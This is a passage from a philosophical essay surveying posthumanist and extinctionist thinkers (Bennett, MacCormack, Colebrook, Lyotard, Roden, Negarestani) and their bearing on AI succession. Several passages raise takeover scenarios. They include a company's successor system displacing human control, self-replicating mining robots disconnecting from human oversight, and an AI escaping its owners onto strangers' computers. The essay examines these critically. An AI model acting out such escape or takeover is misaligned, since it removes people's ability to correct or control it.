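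Bennett replies that she wants people to look for the sources of harm in more places, including energy policy and consumer habits, and that corporate regulation remains one place to intervene. She also holds individuals responsible for how they respond to the assemblages they belong to, and thinks they should ask whether to leave one that is likely to do harm. She compares a person in an assemblage to someone riding a bicycle on gravel, who can lean one way or the other but doesn't control everything. She says that moral outrage is sometimes indispensable, but that too much of it legitimises vengeance. At the end of the chapter she asks whether it might be better to understate the agency of things to hold particular humans accountable, and calls this a matter of political judgment.

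Others have tried to narrow the gap. Crowley, in *Accidental Agents*, argues that political agency can be "both distributed and decisive", so a theorist can attribute it to many actors and still call for action. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, treats AI as an assemblage to show how it structures relations between people, and rejects any idea of an evolutionary journey from human to posthuman. Used this way, the concept of assemblage helps Hornborg's side, because it draws attention back to the people around the machine.

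Much of the dispute comes from confusing causes with responsibility. After a drunk driver hits a cyclist on a wet night, an investigator may list the rain, the worn tyres, the unlit road and the bar that kept serving him. All of these help explain the crash, and some need fixing. Bennett is right that such events have many causes, but the other causes don't reduce the driver's responsibility, because he could have understood the risk and taken a taxi.

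Suppose a company builds a successor. It trains a system to outperform its own staff and sells it to banks, armies and ministries until people no longer control much of importance. Asked who did this, the directors say that rivals forced the pace, investors wanted growth, customers kept buying, and the system itself made most of the later decisions. All of this could be true. Bennett's approach would be valuable before the event, because it would point a government that wanted to stop the company to electricity contracts, chip supplies or its own purchasing as places to act. Her question about leaving a harmful assemblage is also a good one for the company's engineers. But Hornborg and Malm have the better argument about who is accountable afterwards, because the directors, unlike a transformer or a chip, could have declined to release the system.

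Bennett describes the deodand, a rule of English law from about 1200 to 1846 under which a thing that had accidentally killed someone, such as a carriage, was forfeit to the Crown. She offers it as an example of a society that recognised the power of things, but in practice the owner paid. By the 1840s juries were setting large deodands on locomotives after fatal accidents, which alarmed the railway companies. In 1846 Parliament abolished the rule and gave victims' families a right to sue. A law that required a company to surrender a dangerous AI system would work in much the same way, since the company would bear the loss.

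Making the system a legal person could do the opposite. Some years ago the sociologist Mark Carrigan objected to Braidotti's assumption that extending legal subjectivity to nonhumans is progressive. His *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood* returns to the point in connection with large language models. Rights may help a river, but a firm whose robots were legal subjects might use them to shield itself from legal challenge. A company that had built a successor could say that the successor was a person and should answer for itself. Braidotti's insistence on accountability suggests that she would reject this defence, though her theory makes it easier to state.

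AI also poses a problem for the critics. Hornborg limits agency to sentient beings, and Malm limits it to beings with intentions. A steam engine has neither sentience nor intentions, but an advanced AI system might one day have one or the other. It would then share responsibility for what it did, and it might have interests that deserved protection. The directors would still be responsible for making it, just as someone who recruits an assassin is responsible for the murder even though the assassin makes his own decisions.

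## Human extinction without machine heirs: MacCormack and Colebrook

Braidotti, Haraway and Herbrechter reject human supremacy but want humanity to continue. Patricia MacCormack, a professor of continental philosophy at Anglia Ruskin University in Cambridge, shares many of their premises but concludes that people should stop having children and let the species die out. She does not envisage a machine successor. Claire Colebrook, a literary theorist at Penn State University, asks what people are trying to save when they say they want to save humanity.

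### MacCormack's five demands

In *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), MacCormack bases her case for human extinction on what people do to other living things. They breed animals for slaughter, experiment on them, keep them in zoos and clear the forests where they live. She thinks humans are uniquely violent and selfish, and good at inventing justifications for it. Novák (2021) points out in *If the world is dystopic, why fear an apocalypse?* that MacCormack has no interest in how people could live sustainably, because she wants extinction. Many environmentalists would agree with some of her criticisms but would still ask that question.

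MacCormack has summarised the book as five demands: that people give up human privilege, practise abolitionist veganism, stop reproducing, develop forms of expression that don't put humans at the centre, and care for the world until they are gone.

Abolitionist vegans oppose every use of animals, including the kinder ones. A farmer may give his hens a large field and a warm barn, but he still takes their eggs and decides when they die. MacCormack adds that people can never know how other animals communicate, so nobody can claim that the hens agreed. She also criticises animal studies scholars for speaking for creatures that cannot consent to it. She recommends "leaving be", an idea she takes from the French philosopher Michel Serres.

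MacCormack's step from veganism to extinction depends on how she weighs survival. In a line Novák quotes, she says she is not "convinced of the imperative for self-preservation to come before the equality of others". If people's wish to survive as a species has no priority, and the harm will continue for as long as they exist, she thinks they should let the species die out. Anglia Ruskin University's *Manifesto sets out radical solution to the ecological crisis facing the Earth* (2020) describes the proposal as a gradual phasing out of human life. Nobody would be killed, and those already alive would live out their lives looking after one another and everything else.

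The book also defends suicide and euthanasia, and argues for reconsidering the taboos on cannibalism and necrophilia, provided that everyone involved has consented. Novák wonders whether to read it as satire, like Jonathan Swift's proposal that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, but reports that MacCormack rejects this reading. Novák also notes that MacCormack is fairly moderate compared with pro-mortalists, who think it is often right to kill people even without their consent. When the book came out, MacCormack received death threats and invitations from Fox News because of its advice to stop having children, rather than its views on cannibalism.

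Her second demand weakens the case for her third. If everyone became an abolitionist vegan, the slaughterhouses and animal laboratories would close, and much of the land that now feeds livestock could become forest again. People would still plough fields and build roads, so some harm would remain, but that might be a reason to have fewer people instead of none. Also, anyone willing to give up having children for the sake of animals has probably given up eating them already, so if only such people followed her advice, fewer children would be raised by vegans.

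### Why she says "ahuman"

MacCormack wrote *Posthuman Ethics* (2012) before moving away from posthumanism. In Novák's account, she thinks posthumanists, like animal rights campaigners, have kept some of the human exceptionalism they set out to criticise. She took her alternative, the ahuman, from Félix Guattari's writing about cinema. Guattari distinguished the meaning of a film from its "a-signifying" parts, such as colour, rhythm and movement, which affect viewers before they have worked out what the film is about. These parts work without meaning but are not its opposite. In the same way, an ahuman is still a human organism, accountable for what humans have done, but refuses the privileges and identity that usually go with being human.

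The prefix also spares her the trouble that made Haraway drop "posthuman", because "a" doesn't suggest a next stage.

MacCormack also dislikes crediting objects with agency. Alexander, in *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack*, quotes her calling it "a tedious inclination" of posthuman philosophy, "where a chair is no different to a cow or a human". He replies that the philosophers she is criticizing believe all things are equally objects, which doesn't mean they believe all objects are equal. He is probably right, but her remark shows that she draws a line between living things and everything else. It's hard to see how she could group a rack of computers with the cow unless it could suffer.

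She says little about transhumanism and even less about AI. In her closest remark, again quoted by Novák, she prefers "care of the living" to biotechnology's "drive for immortality". None of the five demands mentions machines. Adam Kirsch nevertheless groups her with the transhumanists, as another opponent of human primacy. Readers have to infer her view of AI succession from her premises.

### Reproductive freedom and unequal blame

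MacCormack writes at one point that "all humans should be neutered". The verb is alarming because it usually describes a procedure that owners choose for their pets, and because it recalls the history of forced sterilisation. If she only means to persuade people not to have children, she has a good answer to the charge that she threatens reproductive freedom. She can criticise how people use a freedom without wanting to take it away. A right to have children doesn't show that having them is good, just as a legal right to eat meat doesn't show that eating it is harmless.

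Persuasion is very unlikely to produce extinction. If MacCormack convinced 99 people in every hundred, about 80 million would still go on having children, and if their numbers grew by one per cent a year, there would be eight billion people again in less than five centuries. To prevent this, someone would have to stop the remaining people from reproducing, and the process would no longer be voluntary. She could reply that she wants to start people moving in a certain direction, and Novák quotes her saying that the manifesto "seeks to catalyse". But then she is in practice asking for a smaller population, as Haraway does, and has less reason to insist on extinction.

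Novák's most serious complaint is that MacCormack does too little to distance herself from ecofascism, whose supporters blame environmental damage on overpopulation and often shift the blame to Asian and African countries. MacCormack describes ahumanism as an "inoculation of the earth against the virus of humans", language an ecofascist might use. She replies that her demand applies to everyone and is therefore "the polar opposite of eugenics", because eugenicists select who may reproduce. This answers the charge of selection, but not the complaint that a goatherd in Chad has done far less damage than an oil executive in Houston, and that the people who contribute least to climate change often suffer most from it.

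She could better defend her position by saying that her charge against humanity is mainly about harm to animals rather than carbon. The goatherd also milks and kills his goats, and being poor doesn't make that any less harmful to them. That is a fair reason to ask everyone to be vegan, whatever they earn, but a much weaker reason to ask everyone to be childless. Someone who has harmed few animals, and whose children would probably harm few, would have to give up as much as the executive.

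Even the claim that humans are uniquely violent supports MacCormack's argument less than it seems to. Alexander, who admires Nietzsche, objects that cruelty and exploitation are part of life in general, and that MacCormack never examines the moral standpoint from which she judges people. The difficulty remains whether or not one accepts his Nietzscheanism, because lynxes will go on killing hares after the last human has died. People differ from other animals in the scale of the harm they do and in their ability to feel bad about it and stop. Although MacCormack denies that humans are special, she relies on this ability, since no other species could decide to die out for the sake of the rest.

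### Colebrook's question

In *Death of the PostHuman*, Colebrook (2014) denies that there is any posthuman future in which our species overcomes its short-sightedness and lives in harmony with the rest of life. She thus rejects the happy ending that many posthumanists, and most transhumanists, seem to want. She then asks what reasons there are for wanting humans to survive at all, though she doesn't call on people to stop having children.

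The Czech philosopher Hauser (2024) explains Colebrook's term "anthropodicy" in *Od posthumanismu k hyperhumanismu* ("From Posthumanism to Hyperhumanism"). A theodicy is an attempt to justify God despite the evil in the world. An anthropodicy would be an attempt to justify the continued existence of humans despite what they have done to the world, and Colebrook considers this the more urgent problem. She observes that philosophers have tended to rank other creatures by how much they resemble people, so that an animal able to choose between options has a stronger claim to life than one that isn't. She thinks that without this standard, the value of human life is open to question.

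In her later work, Colebrook examines who counts as "we" when people talk about survival. In an email discussion with David Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues in *Extinction and the Anthropocene* (2022), she said that people tend to confuse two groups. The first is everyone who has ever belonged to the species. The second, which is much smaller, is people who have thought of themselves as members of a single humanity with human rights. A hunter-gatherer ten thousand years ago belonged only to the first. Colebrook suspects that people who say they fear the end of humanity mostly fear the end of the second group's way of life.

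In *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* (2023), Colebrook uses post-apocalyptic films to argue that "the world" in them is affluent Western society, and that saving it means preventing "us" from becoming like "them", the people whom audiences are used to watching suffer. The title describes what she finds in the films and isn't meant as advice. My own test of her thesis is the disaster film *2012*, in which governments build a few giant ships and sell places on them for a billion euros each. Billions of people drown, and the audience is supposed to be relieved because one American family gets aboard.

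For many people the end of the world has already happened. The peoples of the Americas lost their world after 1492, and Colebrook says that in Australia, where European farmers treated the land as untouched, colonisation itself was climate change. Descendants of the colonised peoples are still here. Colebrook thinks people might put less effort into saving the banks and the housing market, and more into finding other ways to live, if they accepted that the present world will end too.

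Much of what Colebrook says about "the world" is persuasive, and it resembles an argument against an empire. Someone in 1930 could have argued that the British Empire did not deserve to survive, and that Britons could not imagine life without it. He would not have been recommending that anybody in Britain die. The empire has since ended, and there are more British people than ever.

Her claims about the species need more support, and she makes it hard to tell which one she is defending. When Bennett and colleagues asked whether she was using "extinction" in two senses, she said she was being "deliberately vague", because people who fear extinction already run the two together. That may be a good reason to describe the confusion, but not to repeat it. Even if a society built on slavery isn't worth preserving, its members and the people it enslaved may still have reason to want grandchildren.

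Hauser reports that Colebrook, in her 2014 book, says neither human nor posthuman life has value, but denies that people should seek their own end. These claims are consistent, because if nothing gives human life value, extinction isn't an achievement either. MacCormack thinks the world would be better without people, and she can think so only because she believes that other lives matter. Taken to its limit, Colebrook's doubt about the value of life would leave no reason to regret the loss of the forests or our own extinction.

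Interviewers asked Colebrook about a similar problem that the critic Timothy Clark had noticed. She denounces human destructiveness in strong moral language, yet seems to reject the standards that would make it wrong. Colebrook answered that no way of living is innocent, because each changes its surroundings, and that the question is whether a way of living leaves room for others. This sensible answer sets a moral standard that a humbler humanity could meet.

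### Her charge against posthumanists

Colebrook said in an interview that self-described posthumanism is "basic humanism". Posthumanists commonly say that humans have no fixed essence and are creative beings who form themselves. Renaissance humanists said much the same in praise of Man. Colebrook thinks posthumanists have kept the praise and extended it to life as a whole.

Hauser applies this criticism to Rosi Braidotti. Braidotti uses the Greek word *zoe* for a self-organising vitality that runs through all living matter and always makes new connections, and she asks people to treat everything that shares in it as equal. From Colebrook's standpoint, as Hauser explains it, Braidotti has stopped privileging humans but never questioned the value of life. She praises all living things, even bacteria, for qualities that humanists praised in people like Leonardo, and doesn't say why something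 that grows and connects should matter more than something inert.

Hauser's own objection to *zoe* is that it makes nature sound too nice. A cat and a mouse are not equals, and he thinks only someone living comfortably in a city, where animals are mostly pets, would look to nature for a model of equality.

Braidotti could reply that value has to start somewhere, and that living things are a reasonable place because things can go well or badly for them. This reply seems right to me, but it works best for creatures that can feel, and *zoe* includes many that can't. Colebrook's charge therefore succeeds against a general reverence for vitality, but it is much weaker against the ordinary view that a dog's pain is bad for the dog.

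### What accepting extinction would do to everything else

Hauser's main objection is practical. In his view, people try to change the economic system largely because they want to survive. If they accept extinction, they lose their reason to act, the system continues, and many other species die with them. Accepting extinction would therefore have the same result for other animals as ordinary greed. He concludes, much as Herbrechter does, that humans have a duty to stay and stop the destruction they caused.

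This argument doesn't work against MacCormack, because she wants people to protect other animals for the animals' sake, a motive that Hauser leaves out. Someone with a terminal illness can still repair the roof for those who will live in the house afterwards. The argument has more force against Colebrook. When Bennett and colleagues asked her why people who accepted the end of their world would live well rather than more recklessly, she pointed to groups that refuse to join in, and later to "buy nothing" groups in her neighbourhood. These groups show that people can live differently, but not that thinking about extinction leads them to do so.

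Hauser also blames capitalism, whereas Colebrook blames civilisation more generally. Fossil-fuelled industry accounts for most of the damage to the climate, which supports Hauser, but Polynesian settlers in New Zealand hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction well before capitalism arrived. Colebrook responds to the complaint that such arguments blame everyone for what some have done. She says that the damage visible in the planet's rocks can only be explained by examining one political and cultural arrangement, in which private owners with private tastes became the model for everybody. She is criticising that model, and most of the people who have ever lived fall outside it. MacCormack can't give the same reply, because she wants all humans to die out.

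### Could a successionist borrow these arguments?

MacCormack's argument depends on relief for other living things, which a machine civilisation might not bring. Machines don't eat meat, so livestock farms would close. But machines need electricity, and a solar panel in a meadow takes light from the grass. They also need land and mined metals. People have at least some selfish reasons to protect the air they breathe and the soil that grows their food, whereas machines could run in air that would kill animals. Effective accelerationists want civilisation to capture ever more energy, and under their programme the sunlight falling on a forest is energy still to be captured.

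A modest machine civilisation, confined to a desert or the Moon, might treat animals far better than people have, and MacCormack would then have to count it as an improvement. But she would have no reason to build it, because the animals would do as well with nobody in charge. She has also said that activists should not replace one dominion with another, as AI succession would. And if all human knowledge "serves human interest", as she claims, machines trained on human writing might keep the attitudes she most wants to end.

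MacCormack's plan has one gap that machines could fill. Seventy years after the last birth, the youngest person alive would be seventy, with nobody younger to grow food, nurse the old or look after nuclear waste. Robots would be very useful then, and caring for the world until people are gone might be impossible without them. But they would be needed as nurses and caretakers, so they wouldn't have to inherit anything and could shut down when the work was done.

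Successionists may find more support in Colebrook, who asks humans to justify their survival and doubts that they can. She also studies survival stories, and Daniel Faggella's speech about handing on the torch of consciousness is one of them. In these stories, something precious must be saved, "we" know what it is, and the loss of a great many people is acceptable. She would ask whose idea of what is precious the machines would carry. A successor built by a few wealthy companies from the records they happened to have would represent consciousness in general poorly.

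She has noticed a similar habit in her own work. She told Bennett and colleagues that she tended to "smuggle my own attachments into heaven", meaning that when she looked for something beyond the present world, she found it in the French theory and Romantic poetry she had spent her career reading. The AI researcher in New York who expected the human spirit to live on in his company's models may have been doing the same with his own attachments.

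Her demand for a justification therefore applies to the machines as well. If humans can't show that the universe needs them, a machine successor can't show that it is needed either. Its intelligence wouldn't help, since she has asked everyone to stop using intelligence as the standard. She doesn't discuss one difference between the two cases, which is that living people would lose something if they were replaced, whether or not they could justify themselves, but a machine loses nothing by never being built.

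## Philosophers of nonhuman successors: Lyotard, Roden and Negarestani

The sun will eventually end life on Earth, even if humanity mends all its ways. Jean-François Lyotard, the French philosopher best known for *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), considered the implications in "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", a talk at the University of Siegen in Germany. The British philosopher David Roden and the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani have since asked what else might come after people. All three take nonhuman successors seriously, but unlike Daniel Faggella, none argues that a more capable being should take over because it ranks higher.

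### Lyotard's two speakers

In *The Inhuman*, Lyotard (1991) divides one talk between two speakers, "He" and "She". The man teases philosophers for preferring questions that nobody can answer. In 4.5 billion years, he says, the sun will explode and those questions will vanish with it, so whether thought can survive is "the sole serious question to face humanity today". He thinks the sun's death would be unlike any death people know, because nobody would be left to know it had happened. When someone dies, their friends remember them, and a novelist who describes the world after a nuclear war can leave one survivor to write it down.

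Philosophers who start from lived experience reply that discoveries about the cosmos hardly touch the world people live in, since even an astronomer sees the sun rise and set when he goes home at night. Woodward (2025) quotes this reply in *The End of Time* before turning to Lyotard, who resisted it. Lyotard's male speaker points out that the familiar world is itself a temporary arrangement of matter.

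The man describes the body as hardware and human language as software. Since the hardware will burn, he says, engineers must find a way to run the software on hardware that doesn't depend on Earth. He uses "without a body" to mean without a human body, because a thinking machine would still need hardware. He believes scientists in fields from dietetics to nuclear physics are already working on this problem, even if they think they are working on health or weapons.

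The sun is too small to explode, but it will swell enormously in about five billion years. Long before that, perhaps in one billion years, it will probably make the Earth too hot to live on. That is still some three thousand times as long as our species has existed. The deadline is a reason to leave Earth eventually, but not to let machines replace humanity this century. People could also send thinking machines to other stars without disappearing first.

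The man then raises a difficulty from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The AI programs of the time applied rules to binary symbols, whereas people cope with vague information, notice what matters without checking everything, and reason by analogy, much as the eye explores a scene. He concludes that the body both supplies thought with energy and is the model for how thought works, so a machine that could do more than logic would need something like a body's way of perceiving.

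This objection is now dated, because language models learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote, and they handle vagueness and analogy fairly well. Lyotard's speaker contrasts digital procedures with reasoning of the form "as p is to q, so r is to s". Hayles's example about kings and queens has this same form.

*Can Desire Go On Without A Body?* notes that the woman agrees with much of what the man has said. But she asks whether his machines will suffer, because she believes real thinking hurts. A writer looking for the right phrase has to push aside the phrases that come easily, and a calligrapher has to empty his mind before the brush will find the right shape. Both give up something comfortable without knowing what will replace it. She argues that a machine perfectly comfortable with its stored data would have no reason to start thinking.

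She also says that thought needs a sexed body. Each sex senses in the other something it lacks and can't possess, and this lack produces desire. She believes that desire starts thought and keeps it from ever finishing. Unless the machines that leave Earth carry some equivalent of sexual difference, she argues, "the pilot at the helm of spaceship Exodus will still be entropy", because a mind that lacked nothing would run down like any other closed system.

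Her argument about sex is the weaker one. Hunger, loneliness and curiosity also involve lacking something, so it's hard to see why sexual desire should be indispensable, and she admits that she doesn't know how deep the difference goes. Most writers will recognise the suffering she describes, but she generalises from how people come to think to how anything must. A chess program finds moves that no player has thought of and, as far as anyone knows, feels no discomfort. She could deny that this is thinking, but then her claim would be partly a matter of definition.

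Her question is still awkward for successionists. If machines can think without suffering or wanting anything, it is doubtful that they would carry on what people value in thought. But if she is right that machines must suffer to think, anyone who builds a successor will be deliberately creating suffering and will need to justify it.

### Development without a purpose

In the book's introduction, Lyotard describes a process he calls "development". Wherever two things are connected, someone can insert a third that regulates the connection better. A baker and a customer who used to barter can use money, then a bank, then software that adjusts the price of bread every hour. Each addition makes further additions possible. Nobody has to want the overall result, and the process has no goal such as freedom or the triumph of reason. Its only limit is the death of the sun. In Lyotard's account, human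 interests come second to the survival of complexity.

Effective accelerationists tell nearly the same story and celebrate it, and Nick Land tells a version in which capital is the process. Lyotard, writing more than thirty years before the e/acc notes, called this story the ideology of his time and said he was not adopting it. He thought scientists and managers used it to justify whatever they were already doing. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, a later interpretation of his solar fable in the light of AI, finds in it "an inevitable disinheritance of the Human". Lyotard was less resigned, and asked what was left of politics except resistance to this process.

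He based that resistance on childhood. A kitten becomes a cat within hours, but a child has to learn how to live among people, and education never fully completes the process. Lyotard calls the child, who can't speak, stand or calculate her own advantage, "eminently the human", because so much is still possible for her. He thinks that adults keep some of this unfinished quality and owe it a debt, which they acknowledge in writing, art and philosophy. He died in 1998, before language models could write poems. His resistance is thin as a political programme, since writing and art have little power to stop industrial development. But it identifies what people stand to lose if everything is judged only by how well it speeds up the system.

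### Roden's wide human

Roden asks what would make something a successor to humanity, whereas Lyotard asked what a successor would need in order to think. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that machines or people of greater than human intelligence would create still more intelligent beings, until humans no longer ran the planet. Roden defends a weaker claim, which he calls speculative posthumanism. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) states it as the possibility that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. Roden says only that posthumans could exist, whereas transhumanists say that enhancement would be good.

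Roden introduces the term "Wide Human" to explain what such beings would cease to be. It refers to the whole system of people and their languages, cities, farm animals, markets and machines. A toothbrush belongs to the Wide Human because it depends on the system and contributes to it. People depend on the system too. For example, nobody could do long division without a way of writing numbers that other people invented. The dependence is also biological, since dairy farmers created conditions in which adults who could digest milk had more surviving children. Roden calls members of the biological species "narrow humans".

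His disconnection thesis is a definition. A being is posthuman if and only if:

1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

A wide descendant is anything that some part of the Wide Human, or an earlier wide descendant, has produced by a technical process. Gene-edited children, uploaded minds and AI systems could all qualify. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) adds that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise, shipwrecks and discarded phones would count as posthuman once they lost their human use. He calls posthumans "feral technological entities" and expects them to have purposes that humans did not set.

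Suppose a company sends robots to mine an asteroid. At first, engineers on Earth supply spare parts and correct the software, so the mine is widely human, as a toothbrush is. The company then upgrades the robots so that they can make their own parts, solar panels and chips, and build more robots. The mine keeps sending metal to Earth for ten years, until the company goes bankrupt and nobody answers the mine's signals. The robots spread to other asteroids and redesign themselves for their own upkeep. The mine came from the human system, a technical change made it independent, and it now has purposes that nobody gave it. By Roden's definition, the mine and every mine it builds are posthuman.

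The mine might be no more intelligent than a beaver, and eight billion people might not notice it. Disconnection is therefore different from AI succession, although it could lead to it. It is also hard to say when the mine disconnected. In 2013 Roden wrote about acquiring the capacity to function and reproduce outside the human network, which the mine had while it was still delivering metal. In 2018 he wrote about beings that act outside the network, which would mean that the mine disconnected after the bankruptcy. People who wanted to prevent a disconnection would have to watch for the capacity, because a machine that could function without them would look like an obedient tool as long as it still served them.

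Roden said in 2013 that the AI of the day had no such capacity, because people had to build and maintain it and other human products supplied its power. That is still true in 2026 of AI systems running in data centres that people repair. A system that escaped its owners and hid on strangers' computers might do great harm, but it would remain widely human as long as it needed those computers.

### His disagreement with critical posthumanists

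Critical posthumanists may object that humanity never had a fixed essence, so there is nothing definite for a successor to replace. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, he answers that these critics assume biological categories can differ significantly only if their members have different essences. But two populations of birds can become separate species simply because they stop interbreeding. Roden adopts the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's flat ontology, in which the world contains only individuals of different sizes, with no essences to sort them into kinds. The Wide Human is then one very large individual, and a disconnection happens when part of it separates from the rest.

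Critical posthumanists also point out that people have always made themselves with tools. Roden agrees, and his idea of the Wide Human depends on it. He adds that earlier changes, such as the move from hunting to farming, took place within the Wide Human, and that no part of it has yet become able to live outside it. The long history of people and tools can't show that no part ever will.

Roden notes in his Hungarian article *Humanizmus, transzhumanizmus és poszthumanizmus* that the critic Neil Badmington offers critical posthumanism as a correction to humanist philosophy, rather than dreams about uploaded minds and intelligent robots. But correcting a philosophy doesn't settle whether the robots will exist. Even if Herbrechter is right about everything the humanists got wrong, the asteroid mine could still break away. A critical posthumanist might fairly reply that Roden's definition leaves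 out who owned the mine and who profited from it.

### Why nobody can judge posthumans beforehand

People who argue about enhancement usually assume that our successors will be better or worse versions of ourselves. In *Posthuman Life*, Roden compares this to projecting a human face onto an empty screen.

Many philosophers since Immanuel Kant have thought that every possible mind must share certain features with ours, such as an experience of time as a flow. If so, we would already know something about what it is like to be a posthuman. Roden objects that we don't understand our own experience well enough to say. He calls the parts of experience that people can't describe "dark phenomenology". Someone can see that two shades of red differ when they are side by side, but can't remember the difference a minute later. Time seems to flow continuously, but nobody can confirm this by paying closer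 attention. If introspection can't reveal the structure of human experience, it also can't show which features every possible mind must share.

Roden imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter any part of its own body as precisely as it likes. People understand one another by considering what each believes and wants. Roden assumes that beliefs depend on a creature's physical state but that nobody can infer them from it. A hyperplastic agent about to rewire itself therefore couldn't tell which of its beliefs would survive the change. It would have no use for the idea of a belief, and humans who tried to bargain with it by asking what it wanted would fail. Roden admits that such an agent may be impossible. His milder example is a population whose members link their brains and share thoughts without words, until they lose the ability to use language. They would have gained one kind of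 thinking and lost another, and we have no obvious way to compare the two.

These examples show that nobody has established the limits of possible minds, not that there are none. In the 2013 paper, Roden is careful to say that there is no reason to think posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle, and that the technology that produced them might also produce interpreters able to think in both human and posthuman ways.

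His other reason for saying that we can't judge posthumans beforehand is that nothing like a disconnection has happened before. Some outcomes can't be worked out from the starting conditions and can only be discovered by letting the process run. For example, no forecaster in the nineteenth century could have predicted the software industry that George Boole and Gottlob Frege made possible by developing formal languages for logic.

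### Whether ignorance is a reason to go ahead

Roden uses this ignorance to argue for producing posthumans. People are responsible for what their technology leads to, so they ought to assess the posthumans it might create. They can do this properly only once posthumans exist, which gives them an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. Roden adds that we can't assume a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

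The conclusion doesn't follow, because we usually assess a dangerous act in order to decide whether to do it. Eating an unfamiliar mushroom can show whether it is deadly, but too late to help the person who ate it. There is also no obligation to give an account of what posthumans are like if nobody makes them.

Roden considers the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on people who propose an activity that might cause widespread harm. He argues that the strictest version forbids everything, including giving up a technology, since that has uncertain consequences too. A reasonable version would require some evidence of danger. He thinks this evidence will appear only when a technology is about to produce a disconnection, so people have to reach that point to find it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is more pessimistic, suggesting that we might not realise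 a disconnection was happening until it was over.

But making disconnection possible is different from going through with it. The mining company could have studied its upgrade on Earth, or left out an essential part that only a factory on Earth could supply. Roden says that disconnection may be partial or gradual, which suggests that people could stop partway. Waiting keeps both choices open, whereas once an agent has disconnected and no longer depends on people, they may have no way to regain control of it.

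Delay can also do harm. Some people might die of diseases that posthumans could have cured, and a country that holds back might only let another go first. These are reasons to compare the harms of delaying and proceeding, and to negotiate with rivals, but they don't come from our ignorance about posthuman minds.

We can also judge what posthumans would do to humans without knowing what posthuman lives are like. Roden discusses Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to keep up, and inhabited planets are ground up for more "productive" uses. Roden says Stross can stipulate that this is dreadful, whereas people facing real posthumans might find them much harder to evaluate. Even if those people had no idea what the traders' lives were like, they would know what it meant to lose their planet.

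Roden's argument weakens the case for successionism more than the case against it. Larry Page called digital life a desirable next step, and Faggella expects a worthy successor to have greater moral value than people do. If nobody can assess posthumans before they exist, neither man can know that he is right.

By 2018 Roden had become more doubtful about his theory. He conceded that it gives no test for recognising a disconnection. He also thought that no government could properly decide whether to cause one, because the decision might change who was entitled to a say in it.

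### Negarestani and the commitment to reason

Negarestani believes that people do share reason with any successor worth calling intelligent. Vincent Lê (2019) explains in *Spirit in the Crypt* that Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under the influence of Land, who uses the prospect of human extinction to show how little human reason can grasp. Ten years later, in *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani relied instead on G. W. F. Hegel and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom.

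The essay that marks the change has two parts. Negarestani (2014) calls his position inhumanism in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* and defines it as "the extended practical elaboration of humanism". Negarestani (2014) explains in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* that to be human is to make a commitment, and that a commitment has consequences its maker may not have foreseen. Suppose a man in 1850 says that everyone who can reason should have a vote. When somebody points out that women can reason, he must either support votes for women or take back what he said. He has learned what he was committed to and has to change his view of who counts as a citizen.

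Negarestani thinks the idea of humanity works in the same way. People who take it seriously will keep finding that they have to give up something they believed about themselves. He borrows Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand and makes inhumanism the wave that erases it. For Foucault, man disappears when an arrangement of knowledge collapses, but Negarestani argues that people do the erasing themselves because they have found reasons to.

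In *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, Negarestani (2022) describes antihumanism and traditional humanism as related positions that both neglect what people can make of themselves. Traditional humanists say that people have a fixed essence, perhaps biological or divine, and antihumanists use science or philosophy to deflate it. He says he now has objections to this text, but leaves them for another occasion.

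*Intelligence and Spirit* applies the idea to machines. *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation between Negarestani and Mackay at the book's launch, starts from the question of what it would mean to speak philosophically of an artificial general intelligence whose capacities at least equalled our own. Negarestani's answer draws on Hegel's idea of *Geist*, or spirit, which he interprets as a mind that exists only among several agents. A person learns to reason because other people challenge what she says and expect her to defend or change it. On this view, a computer that never had to answer to anyone would not be a general intelligence, however many problems it solved.

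Here Negarestani disagrees with Land, for whom whatever wins needs no justification. For Negarestani, the ability to justify and correct oneself is part of intelligence. He can also point out that Land gives arguments and expects readers to follow them, which is odd if reason is merely something that capital will sweep aside. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) adds that Land's version of the inhuman still depends on a despotic image of the human, and capital as Land describes it does resemble a tyrant who wants only to have more.

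Roden would say that Negarestani projects human traits onto successors whose nature is unknown. He uses the term "bounded posthumanism" for the view that every serious agent must be able to answer to reasons, and his hyperplastic agent is meant as a counterexample. He seems to be right that a powerful agent could lack this ability. A system might run an economy or defeat every army without being able to justify anything it did, and refusing to call it intelligent wouldn't help the people it displaced. But Negarestani offers a test that people can apply before they hand over any power. They can check whether a machine takes an objection seriously and changes course when the objection is good, without knowing what it is like to be the machine.

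### Revision or replacement?

Negarestani argues for revising humanity and opposes anyone who would degrade it. A violent takeover would not count as a revision in his sense, because greater strength is not a reason that others have to accept. The same goes for Land's demand that people get out of the way.

However, his theory does not protect the species. The title of Disintegrator's 2023 interview with him about AI, *Human is Not a Thing*, fits his position well. If being human means taking part in the exchange of reasons, machines that took part would be human in the sense that matters to him. Humanity could then survive the death of the last *Homo sapiens*. Glass Bead's *Inhumanism, Reason, Blackness, Feminism* accepts something like this consequence, stating that what human reason reaches for "may cause the human itself to be displaced".

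According to *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, the book's last chapter presents understanding and creating intelligence as the human vocation. The reviewer notes that Negarestani doesn't engage with arguments about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The reviewer also suggests that people living beside much greater minds might be a colonised species or, at best, "pensioners, revered but rendered harmless".

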